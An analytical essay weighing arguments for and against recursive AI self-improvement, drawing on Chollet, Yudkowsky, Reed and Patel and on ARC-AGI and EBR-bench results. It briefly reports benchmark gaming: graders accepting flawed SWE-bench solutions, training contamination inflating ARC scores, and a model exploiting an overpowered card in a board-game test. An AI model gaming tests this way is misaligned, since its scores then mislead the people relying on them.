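Yudkowsky's example of Go is a good counterexample to a general rule that deep skill takes long experience of the world. But Go is unusually well suited to learning by computer, because its rules fully define the game and a computer can generate perfect experience of it as fast as it can calculate. The objection therefore exposes a gap in Chollet's argument without settling how much experience of the world a skill requires, which will differ for Go, plumbing and AI research.

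Machines have one large advantage in collecting experience. A hundred robots recording around the clock would gather 16,000 hours of it in a week, as much as the four-year-old's whole waking life, and their makers could train a single model on all of it. Children can't combine their experience this way. The advantage disappears when each step has to wait for the one before it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a medicine to slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. Running a thousand trials at once wouldn't shorten the wait, because the participants would still age at the same rate.

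### Simulation and robots

Where real experience is slow, developers can try to simulate it. They already train models in virtual environments that resemble video games with a score, and a model can repeat each one an enormous number of times. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, mastered chess this way in four hours. Sceptics quoted by Transformer object that someone has to understand a messy part of the world before simulating it, and that current models don't understand such places well enough to generate realistic data about them.

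The catch is more serious for some tasks than for others. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a controller for a racing drone in simulation, using a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulator's errors. The physical drone then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But physicists understand flight well, and the drone flew a course it had trained for. Folding laundry or cooking in a stranger's kitchen involves soft or sticky materials and cluttered spaces, which are much harder to simulate.

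Training on video is another way around these limits. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mahmoud Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a JEPA model on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The resulting system could plan simple tasks, picking up objects and putting them down, in two laboratories where it had collected no data. The model needed a vast amount of experience of the world, over 60 times as many hours as the four-year-old has seen, but only a few days' worth of experience of a body.

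LeCun told a Paris conference in 2026 that there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that can do what a house cat does, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The premise has held up fairly well so far for physical work in unpredictable places, but nobody has shown that it will hold for decades.

### Mathematics without a body

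In 2026 AI produced important new work in mathematics, a field that requires little interaction with the physical world. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

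In July 2024, the best AI systems were still working on contest problems for school students. That month, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a second program that handled geometry reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by attempting proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The Erdős result is very hard to reconcile with a strong version of Chollet's premise. If nobody could raise a mind's abilities far without giving it a richer body, a system with no body should not have been able to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 80 years. A defender could say that the system learned from mathematics written by people with bodies, and that its training text includes human intuitions about space. That is probably true, but it turns the premise into a claim about inherited knowledge, and it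 means a machine can gain the benefit of a body through human writing without having one.

LeCun has a better defence, because he always granted that language models handle strings of symbols well. He also told Manyika that programs and proofs are special, since a system can rate its own attempts at them. AlphaProof had an environment in Etzioni's sense, because it could try a step and Lean would accept or reject it quickly and without error. No comparable check exists for whether a robot has cleaned a kitchen properly or a new drug is safe. The mathematical results are therefore poor evidence about physical work.

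### How far the premise reaches AI research

AI research relies on experiment more than mathematics does, but on physical work less than cooking does. Nearly everything a researcher does to a model happens inside a computer, and so do most of the results. An AI system can change a training program and measure the effect without handling anything physical. But the measurement is not a proof, since results vary from run to run and small trials are an imperfect guide to full-scale ones. The system therefore has an environment to learn from, though some of the lessons are slow and expensive.

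The disagreement reported by Transformer is largely about how many such lessons there are. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects automated researchers to develop a much more efficient way of learning, after which a small amount of real data would be enough to check that it works in new areas. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, replies that better learning can't help with data that doesn't exist. People learn on the job how to design experiments, judge which ideas are promising and run huge computing clusters, and much of the knowledge involved is in their heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, finds that human experts are already the bottleneck. For example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models to teach the models to resist malicious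 instructions, and there are few to hire.

Reed's most vivid example is the chipmaker TSMC. Reed imagines every employee wearing a camera and narrating the job, and thinks that AI developers would need months of these recordings before they could begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that such frictions would lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. This is plausible for chip factories, but a software-only explosion would run on existing chips and would not require AI to learn how to make more.

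Reed's argument is weaker for research on algorithms, because a missing study is a much smaller obstacle if it takes an afternoon on a few chips than if it takes 60 years. An automated researcher could run many of the missing studies itself and learn from the results, including from its own bad guesses about which ideas were promising. It could do this without a body, but it would need a great deal of computing power, for which it would compete with everyone else at the company.

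## Culture and shared knowledge as the source of ability

An automated researcher that ran its own studies would still start from methods, software and textbooks that people had developed. Chollet's third premise is that most human ability lies in inherited resources like these. If he is right, a better brain in the same civilization would not achieve much more.

### From feral children to civilization

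Chollet bases the premise on four claims, which MIRI quotes in its reply. He says that children who grow up in the wild become "effectively animals" and cannot learn language later. He also argues that people with extremely high IQs would take over the world if the brain were the deciding factor, but they do not achieve proportionally more than others. His third claim is that no individual can build a mind greater than their own, and he expects the same of an individual AI. The fourth is that civilization builds AI, through billions of people and their books, computers and mathematics. He concludes that future AIs will contribute to that process much as people do now.

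Research on cumulative culture gives the premise stronger support. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people outdo other animals because each generation inherits the last one's know-how and adds to it, until the total far exceeds what any individual could work out. One of his cases is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people there ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without following the full recipe, and both died.

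Feral children are weaker evidence. Chollet admits there is little data, and Yudkowsky replies that the cases don't show how much culture contributes. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in a child who never sees, but light doesn't contain the instructions for building it. Nearly every child in the human past had both light and company, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. A language model is also in the opposite position from a feral child, because it is pretrained on far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime.

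### High IQ and chimpanzees

Scott Aaronson answered the claim about IQ by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Chollet could reply that none of them took over the world. Yudkowsky's answer is better. He argues that human brains differ too little for the comparison to be informative, since Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster.

No person could have complex mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal within a species, and people differ mostly in the details. We can infer very little from this variation about what a quite different kind of mind could do.

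Yudkowsky also compares chimpanzees with people, a larger difference. The two share about 95% of their genetic material, but even the cleverest chimpanzees have not built rockets. Anyone who argues that better brains bring little extra power has to explain why the same argument doesn't also rule out the gap between chimpanzees and people.

A defender of Chollet can take most of an explanation from Henrich, who cites experiments in which toddlers reasoned about space, quantities and causes about as well as chimpanzees did, but were far better at learning from others. On this evidence, people owe their lead over chimpanzees mainly to culture, and a chimpanzee with somewhat better reasoning might have achieved almost nothing. But a fairly small biological change in brains made that culture possible by allowing knowledge to accumulate, and the accumulated knowledge produced the rest of the lead.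 Machines that were much better than people at storing, copying and combining knowledge might be a second change of that sort, and existing brains' dependence on culture doesn't rule it out.

Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, and mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. But he argues that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger than the human one and ran faster. Barak's view seems to fit the evidence better than either Chollet's or the lone-genius picture that Chollet attacks. Cases like Sidis's each involve one clever person among billions, whereas an AI company would run an enormous number of copies of its best model.

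### Language models as cultural technologies

Some social scientists doubt that such copies would be a population at all. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call it "fundamentally misconceived" to treat large models as intelligent agents. They class them instead with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have accumulated. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that culture always passes between minds in some external form, such as speech, diagrams or demonstrations, and that a cultural technology changes how it passes. He describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval" more than as minds. Henry Farrell says that this view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side", in a post reproduced in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025).

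The experimental support is fairly old. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested models and children on designing new tools and discovering unfamiliar causal relationships. They concluded that models are efficient imitators but may need more than large-scale text and images to match what a child can do.

Since then, models have produced mathematics that nobody had written down, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which a system that only retrieves information could not have done. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) adds that an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which a foundation had offered a million dollars.

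Farrell and colleagues could reply that the models recombine existing ideas from different fields. Patel would largely agree, since he describes much of this work as searching one field for ideas that fit a problem in another. But human researchers do a lot of that too. If recombining old knowledge is enough to produce important new results, a cultural technology could accelerate AI research, so classifying the models as one is no reason to think they couldn't.

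### Go, chess and the knowledge of crowds

Chollet claims that no individual AI could outdo civilization at building AI. This seems to assume a general rule that no single agent can get much further on any problem than civilization has after serious effort. Yudkowsky replies that the chess computer Deep Blue already disproved this rule. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go in three days, is a more striking counterexample because human skill at Go is plainly cultural. Players learn as children from stronger players and a vast record of past games. Even the most talented person, working out the game alone, could not have beaten a low-ranked professional.

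Its predecessor AlphaGo also did more than repeat what it had learned from people. In its most famous game, AlphaGo played a move, number 37, that it estimated a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) traces the move to the program's practice against itself. Yudkowsky argues that civilization also learned by a kind of self-play, since no aliens taught it, and asks why a machine could not surpass human science in the same way.

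Go players were still far from the limits of the game after centuries of shared effort by talented people, so a large body of human knowledge doesn't show that little remains to find. But the analogy between Go and science fails in another respect, because the rules of Go give an exact score at the end of every game, and scientists have no such score to show them when they are wrong about a disease.

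Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people over the internet. Four strong players advised the crowd, which chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently because speech connects them so slowly. He also concludes that beating a thousand people doesn't take a thousand times the processing power of one.

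That is a reasonable conclusion about voting, but a poor objection to Chollet. Kasparov had learned from coaches, books and other people's games, so both sides drew on chess culture. He also wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game, which suggests that the crowd played much better than most of its members could have alone. And science's great advantage is that people can keep whatever worked and build on it, rather than voting on each move.

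### Does AI research have a score?

AI research is closer to Go than most sciences are, because it has a near equivalent to a score. This is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to train a small language model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026.

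The speedrun is a small example of cumulative culture, with an exact score that shows which contributions are worth keeping. METR cautions that the record includes only the ideas that worked, and that training such a small model probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion weights.

Patel argues that scores like this make AI research especially suitable for automation. Mathematicians want theories that help them understand, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model more capable, so a huge number of well-defined attempts, most of them dull, would be much more valuable to them than to mathematicians.

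However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training when models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss "an excellent research tool".

Pretraining loss has fallen fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. But these figures track loss over time, so they cannot by themselves separate the effect of better ideas from that of more computing power.

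Somebody also has to choose the score. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the critic Cindy Wu objects that defining a measure that a system can't game is "most of the game" in building general AI. Patel answers that many good general measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on documents from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be much harder to game than an ordinary test, but they would also be slower and more expensive to run, which makes them less like Go.

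### Know-how that nobody has written down

Language models have weakened the older form of Chollet's premise because they take in so much of the culture that people have put into words. The modern form concerns tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. An experienced engineer may recognize that a training run is going wrong, or a chip factory technician may recognize that a machine needs adjusting, without being able to explain how they can tell.

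In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that systems become good at what they get to practise. For most jobs, text contains description, commentary and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He suggests that training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For instance, the model Claude writes persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He therefore doubts that better sample efficiency, the ability to learn from fewer examples, would be enough.

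Reed doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap either, partly because some information doesn't exist until customers or voters react to what someone has done. A company that improved its models without this feedback would get higher and higher scores but little else. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. He cites SWE-bench, a programming test on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept.

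Reed makes an exception for programming, because public archives of code record the work itself. That exception matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, since much of AI research is programming. In the essay he does not deny that AI might automate it, only that a system superhuman in every field would soon follow. If he is right, AI could still become rapidly better at AI research while remaining mediocre at running a company or treating patients. He was more pessimistic about the research itself when he spoke to Transformer, suggesting that even a very good automated researcher would be relatively weak at finding new paradigms.

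Peter McIntyre's company needs scarce human experts to help design the training environments that turn expertise into data. Filming the experts at work would probably not be enough, because current training methods require data that is much more structured than a recording. McIntyre told Transformer that a developer who rushes will "just produce slop". Reed cites a similar account from another supplier, Mechanize, in which an engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one weakness in a model.

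At a week per weakness, the work could occupy many people for a long time. But some of that week is ordinary programming, which AI can take over. The expert's judgement is harder to replace, though a company needs less of it if training a model in one subject also improves it in others. Reed has seen no convincing evidence that gains from reinforcement learning carry over widely to other subjects. Patel used to be doubtful about tacit knowledge himself, and wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that reducing rich experience to a text summary would work badly outside software engineering.

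Patel now emphasizes that learning methods carry over even where particular skills don't. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models are now useful in many other subjects. Both are good examples of a general method developed on a narrow task, but they don't show that a general method can work without the missing data, which is Reed's main point.

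### Where better training data came from

If tacit knowledge from many fields were the main source of AI progress, automating the work of machine learning researchers would not speed up that progress much. Patel and Han (2026) collected some evidence on this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, to see how much improvements in recipes and in text had each contributed.

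They could not compare the results by loss, because the models had trained on different text, so they used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss, the field's most exact score, therefore doesn't give a fair comparison of the data that AI companies would most like to improve.

At the largest training budget, 10^19 arithmetic operations, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, and the sum of their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores. If the two factors multiply, the 2025 data and models together needed about one forty-fourth of the computing power that the 2019 data and models did.

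The result fits what Beren Millidge (2025) had argued from experience in the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which also noted signs that algorithms were starting to matter more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress might come from better data, but warns that changing some assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

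Chollet could welcome this finding, since it means models improved largely by absorbing a better selection of human culture. Patel draws the opposite lesson from how people selected the data. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers started from copies of the whole web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. They needed to know about machine learning, but not about medicine or law. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observes that automated researchers could test such choices by training models on different data and comparing them.

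Both readings have some merit. Human culture supplied the material, and people with no special knowledge of most of its subjects found ways to get much more out of it. The second fact counts against the view that each improvement in AI requires new tacit knowledge.

But the experiment doesn't answer McIntyre's argument, because his experts supply material for reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han did not study. Patel and Han also used models that were tiny by current standards. They point out that large models may gain less from careful data selection, and that the main benefit of better model designs was probably to make much larger training runs possible. They also did not test how well artificial text can replace human text. If it is a poor substitute, progress from data could stall, since filtering the same web text again brings limited gains.

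### A culture of copies

AI systems might also develop a culture of their own. Yudkowsky observes that people accumulate knowledge slowly partly because every newborn starts from nothing, whereas a developer can copy what one machine has learned. Cultural change depends on variation, transmission and selection. According to a 2023 paper summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, intelligent machines are already transforming all three processes among people. The same processes are useful for judging what a large group of AI copies could do.

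AI systems have an obvious strength in passing on what they learn. A thousand copies could read one another's notes at once, and the developer could train the next model on the most useful records of their work. At present this is harder than it sounds. Patel complains that a model working with him gradually learns his preferences, then loses that understanding when the session ends. Written notes preserve part of it, but tacit knowledge could be a problem for machines too if a copy can't put what it has learned into words.

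Copies of one model are probably weak on variation. They start with the same knowledge and habits, so they are likely to overlook the same things, and a thousand copies may have far fewer different ideas than a thousand people. Developers can vary the instructions, the training data or the model itself, but adding more agents in parallel would still bring diminishing returns. Selection depends on a reliable test of which ideas work, because without one the copies would spread mistakes as quickly as discoveries.

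All of this is consistent with Chollet's account of where human ability comes from. If ability belongs to large groups that share what they learn, a large group of machines might have a great deal of it. Human culture took thousands of years to develop because people live, learn and talk slowly. An AI company with enough chips could enlarge its group of machines in an afternoon.

### People and AI improving together

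Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, think that people should remain part of the group. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they propose building AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing the errors, so that people and AI improve each other. They consider efforts to remove people from the process as soon as possible both slower and more dangerous.

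Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs typically combined a new method with new data. For example, the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures made possible AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012. These breakthroughs took researchers a lot of work and many dead ends, and a capable AI partner could shorten the search. Weston and Foerster want developers to create tests of research collaboration and train models to do well on them, as developers have done for programming.

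The safety argument is that people who take part in each step have more chances to notice a problem and change direction. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal very effectively. But taking part helps only if people understand the work well enough to object, which will become harder as AI does more of it.

The claim about speed is plausible as long as people are better at some important part of research, such as deciding which questions to ask. But Weston and Foerster offer no experiment comparing the two approaches, and they expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once waiting for a person's contribution takes more time than the contribution saves, a company in a race will have a strong incentive to leave the person out.

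## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

An AI company could fully automate its research and still produce models that each have more skills than the last but learn new skills no faster. According to Chollet's fourth premise, these models would not be getting more intelligent.

### How developers buy skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a single task, however difficult, can't show that a machine is intelligent, because unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" as much skill as they like. In his example, a person who plays chess well must have learned it, since nobody is born knowing the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a strong chess program, because its programmers may have built in what they knew about the game or had it practise on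 more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. If a company trains a neural network to play one video game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. On this view, only the training algorithm is intelligent, however well the network plays. He later compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

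### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at valuable tasks that require it to adapt. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is:

I = Avg [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The average runs over all tasks in the scope, and the sum runs over all curricula that bring the system up to the required skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
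|---|---|
| I | the system's intelligence over a given scope |
| scope | the set of tasks that the comparison covers |
| θ | the level of skill that counts as solving a task |
| ω | the value of reaching that level at that task |
| C | a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training |
| p(C) | the probability of that curriculum |
| GD | generalization difficulty, how far the solution goes beyond what worked in training |
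| P | priors, the relevant information in the system before training |
| E | experience, the relevant and new information it receives during training |

The last three quantities have exact definitions. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that could produce S with the help of X. Then:

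P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | system at step t) − H(S | system and data at step t)] / H(S), summed over the steps of training

GD = H(S | simplest training solution, initial system) / H(S)

A system that starts with a fifth of the information in the solution has priors of 0.2. Experience (E) includes only relevant data that the system has not already absorbed. A slow learner may need to see the same fact ten times before absorbing it, and each exposure adds to E, so E can be well above 1.

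Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with labelled points on a line. Suppose the training data shows that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The further the solution is from anything the simplest rule and the system's starting knowledge provide, the closer generalization difficulty is to 1.

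Now take two systems that reach the same skill on one task, and set ω, θ and p(C) to 1. The task has a difficulty of 0.8 and both systems have priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.8 units of experience and the second needs 7.8:

First system: 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8

Second system: 0.8 / (0.2 + 7.8) = 0.1

The first is eight times as intelligent by this measure, although a customer who only wanted the task done could not tell them apart.

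Nobody can calculate H in general, so the formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's. Chollet also acknowledges that the values ω are subjective, and he offers the definition as a useful guide for research rather than the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one form of intelligence.

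The formula also ignores computing power. A system could use a year of computer time to process each example without lowering its score. Chollet suggests that researchers could add a term for computation, time or energy, but his own measure counts only information.

### From the definition to self-improvement

Chollet claims that skill is not intelligence, and that developers can give a model skill by supplying prior knowledge and data. The argument against recursive self-improvement is an inference from these claims. Suppose automated researchers improve each model by generating more practice problems and training on them with more chips. Test scores rise, but the next skill needs as much data as the last one did. The model and its successors would do badly on research problems for which no practice material exists. The company would keep adding skills, but nothing would make its progress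 accelerate.

This argument assumes that automated researchers would only add skills. But by Chollet's distinction, the training algorithm is the intelligent part, and machine learning researchers spend much of their time trying to improve training algorithms. Chollet also writes that developers can treat building an intelligent system as an optimization problem, with an approximation of his formula as the target. An automated researcher could do the same.

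Chollet's own lab, Ndea, is attempting something similar. The Decoder describes a planned system that would write a program for each new problem and save the reusable parts in a library, so that it would get better at solving problems as it solved more of them. His definition therefore gives no reason to think that a learner can't improve its own learning. At most, it shows that rising test scores are poor evidence of such improvement.

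It is also unclear what counts as the learner. If the learner is the algorithm that trains a language model, its experience includes trillions of tokens, and it looks extremely inefficient. If it is the finished model tackling an unfamiliar problem, everything learned in training counts as priors, and Chollet notes that his measure barely penalizes a system for irrelevant knowledge. So a model trained on most of the internet could score well by solving a strange puzzle after a few tries.

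Both versions matter to an intelligence explosion. The efficiency of training affects how much the next model costs to make, while the efficiency of the finished model affects how well it can do original research. The best-known tests measure the finished model's efficiency.

### Three generations of ARC

Chollet published the first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, with the 2019 definition. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. In one task, every input contains a red shape and a blue shape, and the output shows the red shape moved towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker then gets a new input and has to draw the whole output, including choosing its size. The tasks assume only knowledge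 that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. Each task has its own rule, and developers never see the tasks in the private set, which makes it harder to get a high score by preparing for specific tasks.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in one task. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for an original task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the third test in March 2026.

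ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to find out by experimenting what these actions do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Scoring depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, its efficiency is 0.1, and its score is the square of that, 1%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, predicted that this method would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

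Actions are a fairly good stand-in for E in Chollet's formula, since each one produces new information about the game. Like the formula, a count of actions doesn't include how much thinking the player does.

### The scores

According to Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, then to 75.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that December, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and leading models passed 90% in July 2026. No leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched, and the record was still only 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

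ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for the current leading models, all from November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed account of costs, for an earlier version of the first model. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. That is roughly $340 a game across the 55 games in the test set, compared with about $13 a game for the human testers before bonuses. But Astra needed less experience than people did. On its highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

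That result seriously weakens ARC as evidence that machines are inefficient learners. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than AI, even after AI could finish the games. But it found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, the model generally acts about as efficiently as a person. Astra wrote itself notes in algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

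A perfect score is also above average human performance. The paper says people can solve all the games, but each game only had to be finished by at least two out of ten testers. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Bought scores

The ARC scores may still not measure learning alone. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that leading models had probably had this kind of practice for the first two tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct numbers for ARC's colours, although nobody had given it the numbering or told it which test it was taking.

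The newest scores of some smaller models fit this suspicion. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If the older tests measured a general ability to cope with novelty, we would expect more of that ability to carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. But the games also require skills such as exploring and remembering, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

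ARC Prize deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. But a company could train on thousands of other small games with hidden rules, which would make the private games more familiar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more general objection that a test built closely around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is considering how a later benchmark could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

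### Two settings

The ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored badly on simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long.

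OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it. The model's weights didn't change, but its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Much of what had looked like slow learning was therefore forgetting. A learner's efficiency depends on its memory, and a language model's memory is partly in the surrounding software. This supports Chollet's broader view that ability belongs to a whole system and not just to the mind at its centre. But changing that software took only two settings and no retraining. If such changes can triple a score, an automated researcher might make a system learn faster without changing the network.

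Some harnesses supply skill that the model did not acquire itself. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had done much of the learning. The Decoder reported in its story on OpenAI's result that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to all users if the settings and the cost are clear.

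ARC Prize now reports results with both its standard harness and one that uses the provider's memory features. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% therefore overstates how much the model improved, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

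### Learning from repeated play

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model can learn a longer game. The model repeatedly plays part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. In the standard version, the model plays ten times and can take notes. Its result is the better of its last two scores, out of 21 objectives.

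At first the models barely learned. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that their scores stayed roughly flat, even over 30 playthroughs. Newer models did better than older ones because they played better from the start, as one would expect if their developers had been adding skill rather than the ability to learn.

The models made fairly basic mistakes. In Earthborne Rangers, "fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible decks, even though they knew most playthroughs would not count. Even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though Epoch AI later found that a more detailed guide helped more.

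That changed with GPT-6 Astra in September. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) says Astra scored perfectly in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. The best human tester had also used the card. By finding it, the model arguably learned well, but it could then skip the planning the test was meant to measure. With the card banned, leading models now play better on average than the median human tester, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

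A model could still score high by starting well rather than by improving with practice, so Epoch AI compares its result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs but stopped because the additional ones made little difference.

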